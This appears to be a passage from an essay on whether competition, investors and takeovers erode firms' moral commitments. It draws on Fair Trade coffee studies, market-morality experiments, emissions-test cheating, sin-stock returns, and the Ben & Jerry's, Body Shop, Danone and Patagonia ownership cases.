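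Sales of the two coffees were about 10 per cent higher with the Fair Trade label when the price stayed the same, so some shoppers preferred the certified product.

The second experiment raised the price of both coffees by a dollar a pound, with a sign linking the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the French roast rose by about 2 per cent when its price went from $11.99 to $12.99, but sales of the cheaper blend fell by 30 per cent when its price went from $10.99 to $11.99. Many of the blend's buyers seem to have switched to the one bulk coffee still priced at $10.99.

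The French roast result is imprecise, with a 90 per cent confidence interval running from a 13 per cent fall in sales to an 18 per cent rise. Even a 13 per cent fall would be much smaller than the fall of about a third that past sales data would predict for a similar price increase without the label. However, those data came from temporary discounts, and shoppers may respond differently to price rises. Each condition also lasted only four weeks, so the experiment cannot show whether buyers would keep paying the higher price for years.

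Refusing child labour adds 50p to the cost of a £10 shirt, or 5 per cent, which is a smaller premium than the French roast buyers paid. A workshop whose customers were like them could raise its price by the full 50p, but one whose customers were like the blend's buyers would lose many of them to its rival.

### A paid-for virtue attracts entrants

If buyers pay a premium that exceeds the cost of a commitment, keeping it becomes profitable. Producers who never shared the original moral motive then have a reason to adopt the commitment, and more will do so until the extra profit is gone.

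The Fair Trade coffee market illustrates this process in an analysis by de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*. A cooperative that meets the rules can become certified, but certification does not guarantee a buyer at the Fair Trade price. The expected benefit per pound of certified coffee is

*B* = *s* × (premium over the market price) − *c*

where *s* is the share of certified coffee that sells as Fair Trade and *c* is the cost of certifying a pound. Suppose the premium is 20 cents and certification costs 4 cents. Cooperatives gain as long as they sell more than a fifth of their crop as Fair Trade, so new ones join until the share falls to a fifth and the average gain is zero. If the premium doubles, more join, and the share falls to a tenth. A more generous premium therefore leaves the average producer no better off.

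To test this, de Janvry and his colleagues used records from a large Central American association of coffee cooperatives between 1997 and 2009. Better coffee might be more likely to go to Fair Trade buyers, so they compared batches that the association had split between Fair Trade and other buyers. The association sold only between an eighth and a quarter of its coffee as Fair Trade, though all of it was certified. That share tended to fall when the premium rose, as the theory predicts.

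During the price slump of 2001 to 2003, Fair Trade coffee sold for 60 cents a pound above the market price of 61 cents. Averaged over all the coffee they had certified, the cooperatives gained only 10.4 cents a pound. Between 2005 and 2009, when market prices were above the Fair Trade minimum, the average effective premium seems to have been negative. Over the whole period, the scheme was worth $20 to $50 a year to the median Guatemalan grower, or 4 to 10 per cent of income from coffee. Much of the extra money buyers paid went to certifiers, who earned a fee for each certification and had no reason to limit the number.

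Other evidence from the region is more favourable. *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification*, Dragusanu and Nunn's study of all Costa Rican coffee mills from 1999 to 2014, found that certified mills received higher prices and revenues, especially when the guaranteed minimum was above the market price. Household incomes were also higher, although the gains were uneven. Mills choose whether to be certified, which complicates the comparison with uncertified mills. *Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn 2022) points out that a mill may seek certification because it has just won a lucrative contract with a buyer such as Starbucks. The two sets of results are also closer than they look, since an early version of the Costa Rican work put the gain in export prices at only about 4 cents a pound.

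Excess entry lowers farmers' incomes, but its effect on conduct is less clear. De Janvry and his colleagues saw little sign of improper certification, so the entrants were presumably following the rules, including the ban on child labour. Those rules cover a certified farm's whole crop, even the part that sells at the ordinary price. Buyers of a small quantity of Fair Trade coffee may therefore be paying for better conduct on a much larger quantity. But producers who earn back less than certification costs them may eventually give it up.

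### What measured responsibility shows

Some studies of large companies find that competition improves their conduct. Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied large cuts in American import tariffs between 1992 and 2005, which exposed domestic manufacturers to more foreign competition. She compared how firms in the affected industries changed with how other firms changed over the same period. The exposed firms increased their corporate social responsibility, a broad term for voluntary social and environmental activities. Flammer argues that they were trying to distinguish themselves from foreign rivals.

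*Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2020) reports a similar pattern among about 1,800 firms in dozens of countries between 2002 and 2015. Firms increased their social responsibility activities when competition laws became stricter. The effect was larger in countries whose social norms put more weight on fair treatment and the environment, which suggests that firms were responding to what their customers, workers and suppliers wanted.

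These findings count against the claim that competition makes firms behave worse in every respect. They fit Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction that the concerns of buyers and workers survive intense competition. But an activity that pays for itself by winning customers is not a costly moral commitment, and the measures cannot distinguish such activities from costly commitments.

The international study used data from annual reports, stock exchange filings and the news media, which mostly record what firms choose to publicise or journalists happen to notice. A clothing company could open a community centre, publish a report about it and move its sewing to a subcontractor who employs children. Its measured responsibility might rise even as it abandoned the more expensive commitment. A better test would track conduct that customers cannot see and that clearly raises costs, before and after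 competition increases.

Results may also differ by country and industry. *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?* uses Chinese data from the early 2000s to argue that stronger competition can worsen firms' conduct in some industries.

### When a scruple survives on price

Buyers can reward only what they know about. A shopper cannot tell from the taste of coffee how the farm treated its workers, and a dishonest seller can make the same claims as an honest one at no cost. Suppose buyers would pay 60p extra for a shirt made by adults, but only half of them learn who made it. The seller then earns an average of 30p extra a shirt, which does not cover the 50p cost of employing adults. An inspection scheme that informed every buyer would raise the average to 60p, leaving up to 10p a shirt to pay for the inspections.

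The extra cost also has to be small enough for buyers to accept. Farm-level costs are often a tiny part of a retail price. Hainmueller and colleagues added a dollar to the price of a pound of coffee, ten times the standard Fair Trade premium at the time. The grocery chain had previously charged nothing extra for certified coffee. A retailer that can absorb a few cents a pound can sell certified coffee even if some customers don't care about certification.

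Limits on entry matter most to producers who hope to profit from their scruple, or who pay for it on everything they produce but recover the cost on only part. A cap on certified coffee would have let each cooperative sell more of its crop at the higher price, but it would also have shut out other farmers, some of whom may have been poorer. A strong brand limits imitation without a formal cap, which is one reason Nike can afford to act on more scruples than its subcontractors can.

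A firm can keep a scruple without any of these advantages if its rivals have to bear the same cost. Hainmueller and colleagues found that a 1 per cent rise in the price of one unlabelled coffee reduced its sales by about 4 per cent, because shoppers could easily choose another. Demand for coffee as a whole responds far less to price. A roaster who was alone in raising prices by 5 per cent would lose about a fifth of her sales, but she would lose much less if the whole trade did the same. If both shirt workshops have to employ adults, the price can return to £10 and each owner can again earn 50p a shirt. A law can impose that cost on both, but Shleifer doubts that governments with weak enforcement will succeed, and a workshop that evades the law saves 50p on every shirt.

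## How competition changes the conduct of those who stay

The owner in Shleifer's account starts hiring children because her income falls, but she might also do so if her income held steady. She sees her rival prosper without anyone shunning him, and child labour begins to look normal. She can share the blame with the retailer who wanted a cheaper shirt. She may also decide that refusing is pointless because the retailer would buy from her rival instead.

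### The replacement excuse

The replacement excuse is the argument that refusing to do something wrong changes nothing because someone else will do it. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) notes that Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 both used it to defend British arms sales.

If only consequences matter, the excuse that someone else would do it anyway is sound when a replacement is certain to do at least as much harm and refusing has no other effect. An engineering company that turns down a weapons contract prevents no harm if a rival with spare capacity builds the same weapons at the same price. If the rival is also less careful about who receives them, refusing makes matters worse.

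However, rivals often replace only part of what a withdrawing supplier sold. The withdrawal raises the price a little, so other suppliers sell more and some buyers stop buying. If a 1 per cent price rise leads the other suppliers to offer 4 per cent more and buyers to want 1 per cent less, withdrawing 1,000 units reduces total sales by about 200. The reduction is close to zero only if rivals can expand almost without limit at the same unit cost.

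The excuse that a rival would do it anyway can hold for each supplier without holding for all of them together. If only two companies can build a weapon, and each builds it because the other would, either can truthfully say that its own refusal would have changed nothing. But if both had refused, nobody would have built the weapon. The excuse is also irrelevant to an owner who thinks it wrong to employ children herself, whatever her rival does.

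### Mice and money

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested whether markets make people more willing to cause harm. Each participant decided whether one mouse would live or die, and watched a video of mice dying in gas. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the researchers bought and cared for those that participants saved.

Some participants chose alone whether to take €10 or save a mouse's life. Others bargained in pairs over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) describes a third group, which traded in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers. Of those who decided alone, 46 per cent took the money. In the pairs, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less, as were 76 per cent in the larger market.

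Falk and Szech also offered people deciding alone a range of sums, up to €50, to kill a mouse. According to a passage quoted in *Markets Tempt*, 27 per cent refused even €50. It therefore took up to €50 to make people deciding alone as willing as sellers in the pairs were for €10 or less. But markets did not sway everyone, since about a quarter of traders in the larger market never traded.

In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk suggested that people in large markets excuse themselves by thinking that someone else would trade if they did not. Pairs did not have this excuse, because either person could save the mouse by refusing to trade. Since the share willing to let the mouse die was almost as high in pairs as in the larger market, something else must explain most of the increase.

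### One decision or ten

One possible explanation is repetition, since participants who decided alone decided once, while those in the markets traded over ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of repetition from that of market interaction. Their participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but doing so cancelled a 60-franc donation that would have paid for surgery for a leprosy patient in India. Some bargained over the money in pairs and others decided without bargaining, either once or ten times.

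| Share willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without bargaining | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

Comparing one round without bargaining to ten rounds in a market reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But when both conditions have the same number of rounds, the market makes no significant difference.

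Part of the effect of repetition comes from how the researchers counted. Like Falk and Szech, they classified people by the lowest sum they accepted in any round, so one lapse in ten rounds was enough to count someone as willing to cancel the donation. When people were classified by their median choice, about 57 per cent were willing to cancel it for 10 francs or less, with or without a market, which is still more than in a single round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some people treat a good choice in one round as permission for a worse one in another.

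These results undermine the claim that trading itself corrupts people, though Bartling and colleagues do not rule out that some markets do. They offer little reassurance about firms, which face the same temptations year after year. A rule against hiring children has to hold every time, so a single lapse matters more to the children than the median choice.

### When one refusal makes no difference

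Ziegler and colleagues also had participants make the individual decision as many times as the market decision, and found some moral erosion in markets where each person could trade only one unit. But they were mainly interested in what happens when traders are easy to replace.

In one experiment, each trade earned money for the traders and cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one version, each trader could exchange only one unit, so a refusal could reduce the total number of trades. In another, any trader could serve the whole market, so someone else could make every trade that a scrupulous person declined. The share of participants who tried to make trades that brought them a tiny gain and did comparatively large harm was 16 per cent in the first version and 83 per cent in the second. In the second version, the amount traded was statistically indistinguishable from what entirely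 selfish people would have traded.

Most of this erosion came from people with ordinary scruples adapting, rather than from selection, in which the few least scrupulous traders take over most of the business. When the researchers ran the unrestricted market with participants who all had close to median moral preferences and knew this about each other, the erosion was just as severe. In further sessions, people traded more when the researchers led them to expect more activity from others.

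The excuse that someone else would make a harmful trade anyway can also become true because traders believe it. Suppose a trader has two potential replacements. If each would independently accept the trade 16 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one accepts is 29 per cent. If each would accept 83 per cent of the time because they expect others to, the chance is 97 per cent. With nine potential replacements, the chance is 79 per cent even at the lower rate, so in a large market the excuse can be accurate even when most people would refuse the trade.

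Moral norms may limit how far people excuse a selfish act on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. Bartling and Özdemir tested this "replacement excuse" in experiments. The 2017 version of their paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, reported that people did not use the excuse when a norm classed the act as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly when no such norm existed and someone else could take their place. The 2023 version concluded more cautiously that the data were consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse's influence.

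The vaccine experiment is hard to reconcile with the stronger version. Ziegler and colleagues found that 841 of 1,022 participants rated it socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF. Disapproval of trading was about the same among participants from the one-unit market and the unrestricted one. Those in the unrestricted market still recognised the norm but stopped following it. People may follow a norm when one or two others could replace them, but not when almost anyone could.

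Buyers behave better when they can choose a less harmful product. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao set up laboratory markets in which buyers could pay to avoid harming a third party. Fair and unfair products coexisted. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Swiss participants made the fair choice about 14 percentage points less often in the market than when deciding individually, though the gap was significant in only some analyses. The gap was slightly larger among Chinese participants. Each person could trade only one unit, so buyers had little reason to think that someone else would do the harm anyway.

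### Forty-five experiments on one question

Experiments involving mice, leprosy patients and vaccines have given different answers, which may depend partly on how each experiment was designed. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to design their own online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly selected 50 of the 95 submitted designs, and 45 teams delivered working software. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people, about 400 per design, to a competitive or non-competitive version.

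The designs varied widely. In one, people earned 10p for each puzzle they reported solving, and in the competitive version they got a 70p bonus for reporting more than another participant. The measure of morality was how much they exaggerated. In another, the person who did best at a dull task in a group of 25 won £10, and everyone then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by 0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person who competed behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile of those who did not. This may be an overestimate, since the effect falls to 0.066 standard deviations when the analysis excludes four designs in which dropout rates differed between the versions with and without competition.

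The true effect also varied between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.17, about twice the size of the average effect. On those figures, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. In the data, seven designs showed a harmful effect at the 5 per cent level, two showed a beneficial one and 36 were inconclusive.

This is why a single experiment cannot settle the question. Recruiting more people makes the result for one design more precise, but it does not show whether another reasonable design would give a similar result. Huber and colleagues calculate that even with unlimited participants, a randomly chosen design could produce a result anywhere between −0.42 and 0.25.

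They could not explain most of the variation. Designs that other teams rated more highly did not produce systematically different results, although the average harmful effect was clear only in the lower-rated half. In 26 designs, moral conduct affected the chance of winning, as a scruple does when it raises a firm's costs. The effect was not clearly different in those designs, but there were too few of them to compare reliably.

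One team had participants play a number-guessing game against each other and then a separate game that tested their honesty. A team member reports in Medical Xpress' *Does competition make us less moral?* that only the losers became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations. If that held for business, competition would most harm the conduct of firms that are falling behind. But the team found this pattern while exploring its data, after its main test had shown no significant effect, and nobody had yet replicated it.

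### Car inspectors with rivals nearby

Outside the laboratory, *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private testing stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less, but they could compete by passing cars that should have failed. Most stations also repaired cars, and an owner whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return the next year.

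A car was 0.07 percentage points more likely to pass for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of the station, or 0.09 points after allowing for the car's age, mileage, model and area. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, this means that one more rival led stations to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival had roughly three times that effect.

Areas with many stations might differ in other ways, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other stations were near. Each rival raised the pass rate for older cars by 0.25 percentage points, but competition had almost no effect on cars built from 2001 onwards, whose test results were harder to manipulate.

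Each nearby rival raised the pass rate at new stations about four times as much as at established ones. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead a race to the bottom. But new stations without nearby rivals had a pass rate almost a percentage point lower than established ones. On these estimates, new stations were more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals nearby, and the average number was 1.6. Newcomers do not seem to have started out less honest, but they had few regular customers and about three-quarters closed within two years.

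Competition probably accounts for only part of the cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. The stations' prices were also fixed, which is the condition under which Dewatripont and Tirole expect competition to encourage misconduct that customers want, so the finding may not extend to firms that compete on price. Carmakers do compete on price, however, and Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions.

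### From individuals to firms

In the laboratory experiments, individuals play for small sums, usually for about an hour. They can't go bankrupt, have no reputation to protect, and don't depend on the proceeds to support a family. The small average effect that Huber and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to how far a firm's standards will fall over ten years. Over that time, small lapses might build on one another. In the leprosy experiment, average behaviour stayed about the same from the first round to the tenth, but ten rounds in an afternoon cannot rule out a slower decline.

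Firms divide decisions among several people, which gives each of them more excuses. A purchasing manager who dislikes a supplier's labour practices can tell himself that the board wants lower costs and would replace him if he objected. The board can tell itself that a competitor would place the same order. But a firm can also write down a rule and have auditors check that it is followed, which may help the firm resist a temptation that an individual would give in to.

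How easily others can replace a firm probably matters more than how many competitors it has. The two shirt workshops sell identical shirts, so if one turns down an order, the other can usually fill it, as in the unrestricted vaccine market. A company with equipment or skills its rivals lack can prevent some harm by refusing, even in a crowded industry.

Owners who give up a scruple because they expect to be replaced may still believe in it, as most participants in the vaccine experiment seem to have done. They might return to it if competition eased, whereas owners who have come to see child labour as normal might keep using it.

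## Owners, takeovers and the fate of ethical brands

An owner can keep a moral commitment all her life, and the firm can still drop it after she retires or sells. If outside shareholders hold most of the shares, a buyer may not need her consent. Rivals threaten the commitment only if they can undercut her, while a buyer threatens it whenever the firm would be worth more without it, even if no rival is close.

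Firms that face little competition in their product market are often the most exposed to takeover. A strong brand or a wide margin lets a firm spend money on its ethical commitments, and a bidder who acquires the firm can end that spending and keep the money as profit.

### What a bidder gains by stopping

Suppose a listed clothing company earns £10 million a year after spending £2 million on better conditions in its suppliers' factories. Profits are steady and investors want a return of 10 per cent, so the company is worth £100 million. Without the spending it would earn £12 million and be worth £120 million. A bidder could offer the shareholders £115 million, stop the spending and still gain £5 million.

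Ending a yearly cost *C* adds *C*/(*k* − *g*) to a company's value, where *k* is the return investors require and *g* is the rate at which the cost would have grown. If the company's profit and moral spending both grow by 3 per cent a year, the company is worth about £143 million and ending the spending adds about £29 million. With or without this growth, the bidder can pay up to 20 per cent above the market price, because the spending equals 20 per cent of the profit left after it.

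That is often too little to justify a takeover by itself. Shareholders commonly hold out for 20 to 40 per cent above the market price, and the bidder also has to pay lawyers and bankers. A commitment of this size is more likely to be the deciding factor when the bidder also expects to save money elsewhere, for example by merging two head offices.

A bidder gains less from ending the spending if it attracts customers. If shoppers who care about factory conditions bring in £1.5 million of profit a year, ending the spending raises annual profit by only £500,000, which is worth £5 million. The bidder gains only the part of the cost that the owners were paying themselves, which is also the part that intense price competition removes in Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

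### Investors who refuse to own a sinful company

Some investors refuse to hold shares in companies they disapprove of, which can reduce what a takeover bidder gains. In *The price of sin*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) found that institutions held about 23 per cent of the shares in American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, compared with 28 per cent in similar companies. Pension funds, universities and other institutions open to public criticism accounted for the gap. Mutual funds and independent advisers, a category that includes hedge funds, did not hold smaller stakes in the alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies.

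Between 1965 and 2006 these "sin stocks" returned 0.26 to 0.29 percentage points a month more than comparable shares, or a little over 3 points a year. Their prices were also 15 to 20 per cent lower relative to measures such as book value. Low prices raise the cost of capital, since a company whose shares sell for that much less has to issue 18 to 25 per cent more of them to raise the same sum.

If investors treated the clothing company like a tobacco company once it stopped spending on factory conditions, its £12 million of profit would be worth between £96 million and £102 million, instead of £120 million. The bidder's gain would almost disappear or become a loss. But the discount might be smaller for the clothing company, because few investors know what goes on in a supplier's factory. A buyer who does not need to sell shares to the public can also ignore much of the discount. Hong and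 Kacperczyk suspect that many companies in sinful industries never list their shares because so many investors avoid them.

The higher returns have other possible explanations. Tobacco companies faced large lawsuits for much of the period, and investors may have demanded extra return for that risk, or the lawsuits may have turned out better than investors expected. Excluding tobacco companies, the advantage was still 2.5 percentage points a year, though gambling companies may also have done better than expected. The advantage was about the same size in Canada and seven European markets, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

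Refusing to invest in companies also does not always lower their share prices. Hong and Kacperczyk cite a 1999 study by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, which found that the boycott of companies operating in apartheid South Africa had little discernible effect on their valuations. South Africa was a small part of these companies' business.

Where avoiding sin stocks makes capital cheaper for ethical firms, the investors who avoid them earn lower returns. Suppose sin stocks make up 5 per cent of the market and return 2.5 points more than other shares. An investor who leaves them out then earns 0.125 points less a year than one who holds the whole market, and is about 6 per cent poorer after 50 years. By the share equation, such investors' share of all wealth would take more than 1,700 years to fall from half to a tenth. Broader restrictions can cost much more. Hong and Kacperczyk cite an estimate that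 investing only in socially responsible mutual funds could cost the equivalent of 0.3 per cent a month. If the growth of these investors' wealth slowed by that full amount, the same fall would take about 60 years.

The process also slows itself down. As investors without this scruple become richer, they can buy more of the shares that others avoid, which raises their price and reduces the extra return. Ethical investors then fall behind more slowly, but ethical firms lose some of their advantage in raising capital.

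### Hedge funds and responsible companies

An investor can change a company without buying all of it. To raise the share price, activist hedge funds buy a small stake and then press the managers or campaign to replace them. *Why Activist Hedge Funds Target Socially Responsible Firms* (DesJardine, Marti and Durand, 2020) examined campaigns in the United States between 2000 and 2016. The study covered 506 campaigns, and the average company had about a 3 per cent chance of facing one, according to The New York Times' *Companies that spend on social causes risk hedge fund challenge* (2020).

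Institutional Investor's *Activist Hedge Funds Can Smell Greenwashing, Study Finds* reports that companies whose social responsibility scores were two standard deviations above the average had a 5 per cent chance of facing an activist hedge fund campaign. If these are yearly chances, about 26 per cent of average companies and 40 per cent of highly responsible ones would face a campaign within ten years. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one company in 44 scores that high, so the figures are weak evidence about firms with one or two modest scruples.

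DesJardine told The New York Times that funds may see spending on social responsibility as a sign of waste and of managers who are not focused on short-term returns. If so, a fund might not object to the moral commitment itself, but expect to find other costs to cut. Part of the effect would then come from loose management that happens to accompany a high responsibility score.

DesJardine and colleagues found that the effect was weaker in industries where social responsibility was common, and stronger where a company's financial communication was vague. A company may therefore be safer from its own shareholders when its rivals spend money on similar things. *Why activist hedge funds target socially responsible firms*, a summary of the research for executives and investors, adds that the funds tend to suppress a company's socially responsible activities once they have targeted it.

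### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 1978, and Unilever bought it in 2000. The sale agreement gave Ben & Jerry's an independent board and let it continue its social mission and charitable work. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), few acquired companies keep so much freedom. Relations between the two companies broke down after 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank.

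In 2024 Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors sued Unilever. They accused it of censoring the brand's statements on Gaza, trying to suppress criticism of Donald Trump and ousting a chief executive who supported the brand's activism. They also said Unilever had not made payments it promised in a 2022 settlement, including $2 million for Palestinian almond farmers. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

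Greenfield resigned from his ceremonial role in September 2025, saying the promised independence was gone, as Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026) recounts. That December, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, and Anuradha Mittal lost her post as chair of the independent board. She has sued both companies for defamation, claiming they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Magnum alleges that she was abusive and fostered a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

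The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which gives grants to non-profit groups, joined the lawsuit after saying that Magnum had stopped funding it (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). By July 2026 the foundation was warning that its operations were at risk, though Magnum said it was firmly committed to providing the money (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). Magnum's investors had meanwhile asked for more openness about the brand's finances and the effect of its activism (ARY News, *Magnum Faces Pressure Over Ben & Jerry's Issues*, 2026).

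In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, but he let the claims over missed payments go ahead. Days later Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors with careers in civil rights and social justice. The company also signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn*, that the appointments were improper and that the changes were meant to weaken the social mission. A company spokeswoman said they followed the merger agreement.

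Magnum itself says the brand is thriving, so business failure cannot explain any of this. The activism may even pay for itself in ice cream sales. But Unilever also sells Dove soap and Hellmann's mayonnaise, and a customer angered by a statement on Gaza can boycott those too. A political stand can therefore cost a parent company more than it costs the brand, which gives the parent a reason to stop statements that an independent Ben & Jerry's would have been happy to make.

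Much of the activism has continued under Magnum. In September 2026 a spokesperson listed recent causes for Food Processing, including voting rights, refugees and trans rights, along with an anti-authoritarianism campaign tied to a new flavour. If the directors' allegations are true, the owners have objected mainly to the stands most likely to cause them trouble.

In October 2026, the founders of Ben & Jerry's were discussing a plan to buy the company out of Magnum and give employees shares in it, according to Boursorama's *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*. Magnum replied that the brand was not for sale, and that a separation would reduce investment in the social mission and raise prices.

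### The Body Shop

Anita Roddick founded The Body Shop in 1976 and made it famous for opposing animal testing and buying ingredients through fair trade. SDP Noticias' *¿Quién es el dueño de The Body Shop?* traces the company's sale to L'Oréal in 2006, to the Brazilian cosmetics company Natura in 2017 and to the German investment firm Aurelius in November 2023. The Body Shop became insolvent in 2024, and jobs were lost and shops closed. Another investment group, Auréa, bought the British business later that year.

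Unlike Ben & Jerry's, The Body Shop did fail commercially, but probably not because of the cost of its principles. SDP Noticias blames years of poor management and Aurelius's lack of experience in cosmetics. A breakdown of the company's costs would be better evidence. If fair-trade ingredients added 10p to the cost of a £10 lotion, dropping them would save 1 per cent of revenue. That would not rescue a chain that had lost a fifth of its sales while its rents stayed the same.

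The Body Shop's principles had also become less distinctive. In a fiftieth-anniversary statement carried by Newsbeast's *Η The Body Shop γιορτάζει 50 χρόνια* (2026), the company said people now take for granted the practices it pioneered. The European Union has banned the sale of cosmetics newly tested on animals since 2013, so rivals also bear any compliance costs and shoppers have one less reason to choose The Body Shop. Losing this distinction can hurt a brand even as the conduct it campaigned for spreads, much as new entrants in Fair Trade coffee competed away the reward for certification.

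Its later owners still seem to value the reputation. The anniversary statement renewed the company's commitments to women and girls, sustainability and fair trade, though this does not show how much the company spends on them. *Serruya Private Equity Appoints Jenny Frankel to Support Retail Strategy* (Toneguzzi, November 2026) reported that Serruya, which owns the Canadian business, had chosen an entrepreneur known for vegan and cruelty-free cosmetics to lead the brand.

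### Danone

In 2020, shareholders of the French food company Danone voted to write social and environmental aims into its articles of association. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, then campaigned for new leadership, and in March 2021 the board removed Emmanuel Faber, who ran the company. Emilio Marti, who worked on the hedge fund study, wrote in Rotterdam School of Management's *Why activist hedge funds are a problem for CSR* that Faber's departure disappointed but did not surprise him.

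Investors also had ordinary reasons to be unhappy. Danone's shares had lagged behind Nestlé's, and the pandemic had reduced sales of bottled water in restaurants and airports. Marti's figures are a reason for caution about blaming Faber's principles. If highly responsible companies face a 5 per cent chance of a campaign and average ones 3 per cent, three in five campaigns against highly responsible companies would have happened anyway, even if responsibility causes the whole difference. The figures also come from American companies, and Danone is French.

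Danone kept its social and environmental aims in its articles of association after Faber left. His removal shows that investors can replace a chief executive who champions such aims, but not that they made the company abandon them.

### Ownership that a buyer cannot acquire

Founders who want their commitments to outlast them can try to put control of the company beyond a buyer's reach. In 2022 the family of Yvon Chouinard gave away Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company he had founded. All the voting shares, 2 per cent of the total, went to a trust set up to protect the company's values. The other 98 per cent went to a non-profit that spends the dividends on environmental causes. These shares carry no votes, so buying them would not give a bidder control.

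A public benefit corporation, a form some AI developers have adopted, offers weaker protection. In Delaware, where many American companies register, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its charter and the interests of others affected by its conduct. This protects directors who turn down a profitable but harmful course. However, shareholders still elect the directors and can sell their shares, and a buyer with a majority can appoint a new board and vote to drop the public benefit from the charter.

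A founder can go further by permanently transferring the company to an industrial foundation, which *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) describes as having no owners or members. The foundation may earn profits but can distribute them only to charity, so nobody would gain personally from selling the company. Industrial foundations are most common in Denmark, but foundations elsewhere own companies such as Bosch and Rolex.

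Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. They estimated that 30 per cent of the foundation-owned companies survive for more than 40 years, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

Part of this gap arises because founders usually give a foundation a company that is already well established. Suppose a third of ordinary companies reach the age of 20 and a tenth reach 40. A company that has reached 20 then has a 30 per cent chance of reaching 40, whoever owns it. If every founder waited 20 years before setting up a foundation, the whole gap would appear even if foundations did nothing to help companies survive.

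Thomsen and colleagues avoided some of this problem by allowing for size, profitability and industry. They found that foundation-owned companies had about 36 per cent lower odds of closing or disappearing in a merger than other companies. The difference was smaller when they compared foundation-owned companies with family-owned ones alone, and could have been due to chance. A committed family may therefore protect a company about as well as a foundation does, at least until the heirs want to sell.

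Foundation-owned companies also relied less on debt, which helps a company survive a bad year. Equity made up 52 per cent of their assets, compared with 42 per cent at other companies. Their boards held managers accountable, and after a loss their managers were more likely to leave than those of family-owned companies.

A foundation that will not give up control cannot raise much money by selling shares, so the company it protects may grow more slowly than its rivals and lose market share to them, even though nobody can buy it. A foundation also protects its founder's aims whether or not they are ethical. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, controls one of the world's largest brewers, whose shares Hong and Kacperczyk would class as sin stocks.

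Ben & Jerry's relied on promises in a merger agreement with a company that owned it outright, with no trust or foundation in control. In a later dispute between the two, the court found that the people most concerned to enforce those promises had only a limited right to do so. A founder who relies on a contract needs to name someone who can sue if the new owner breaks it, and ensure that the owner cannot dismiss that person or cut off funding.

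### Famous failures and the missing comparison

People remember The Body Shop's insolvency because the brand was famous. Most ordinary soap companies that opened in 1976, as it did, have probably closed too, but few people could name one. Thomsen estimates that only one in ten ordinary Danish companies survived beyond the age of 40. The Body Shop was 47 when it became insolvent, and Ben & Jerry's is still trading at 48, so both have done well by that standard. However, this comparison is also biased, because choosing famous brands leaves out the ethical start-ups that failed early.

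A fair test would match every company that announced an ethical commitment at its founding with an ordinary company of the same age, size and trade, and follow both groups for decades. Such studies are hard to find. The hedge fund research has a comparison group, but it measures companies' risk of facing a campaign, not what happened to them afterwards. The Danish study compares forms of ownership, but many foundation-owned companies have no unusual moral commitments.

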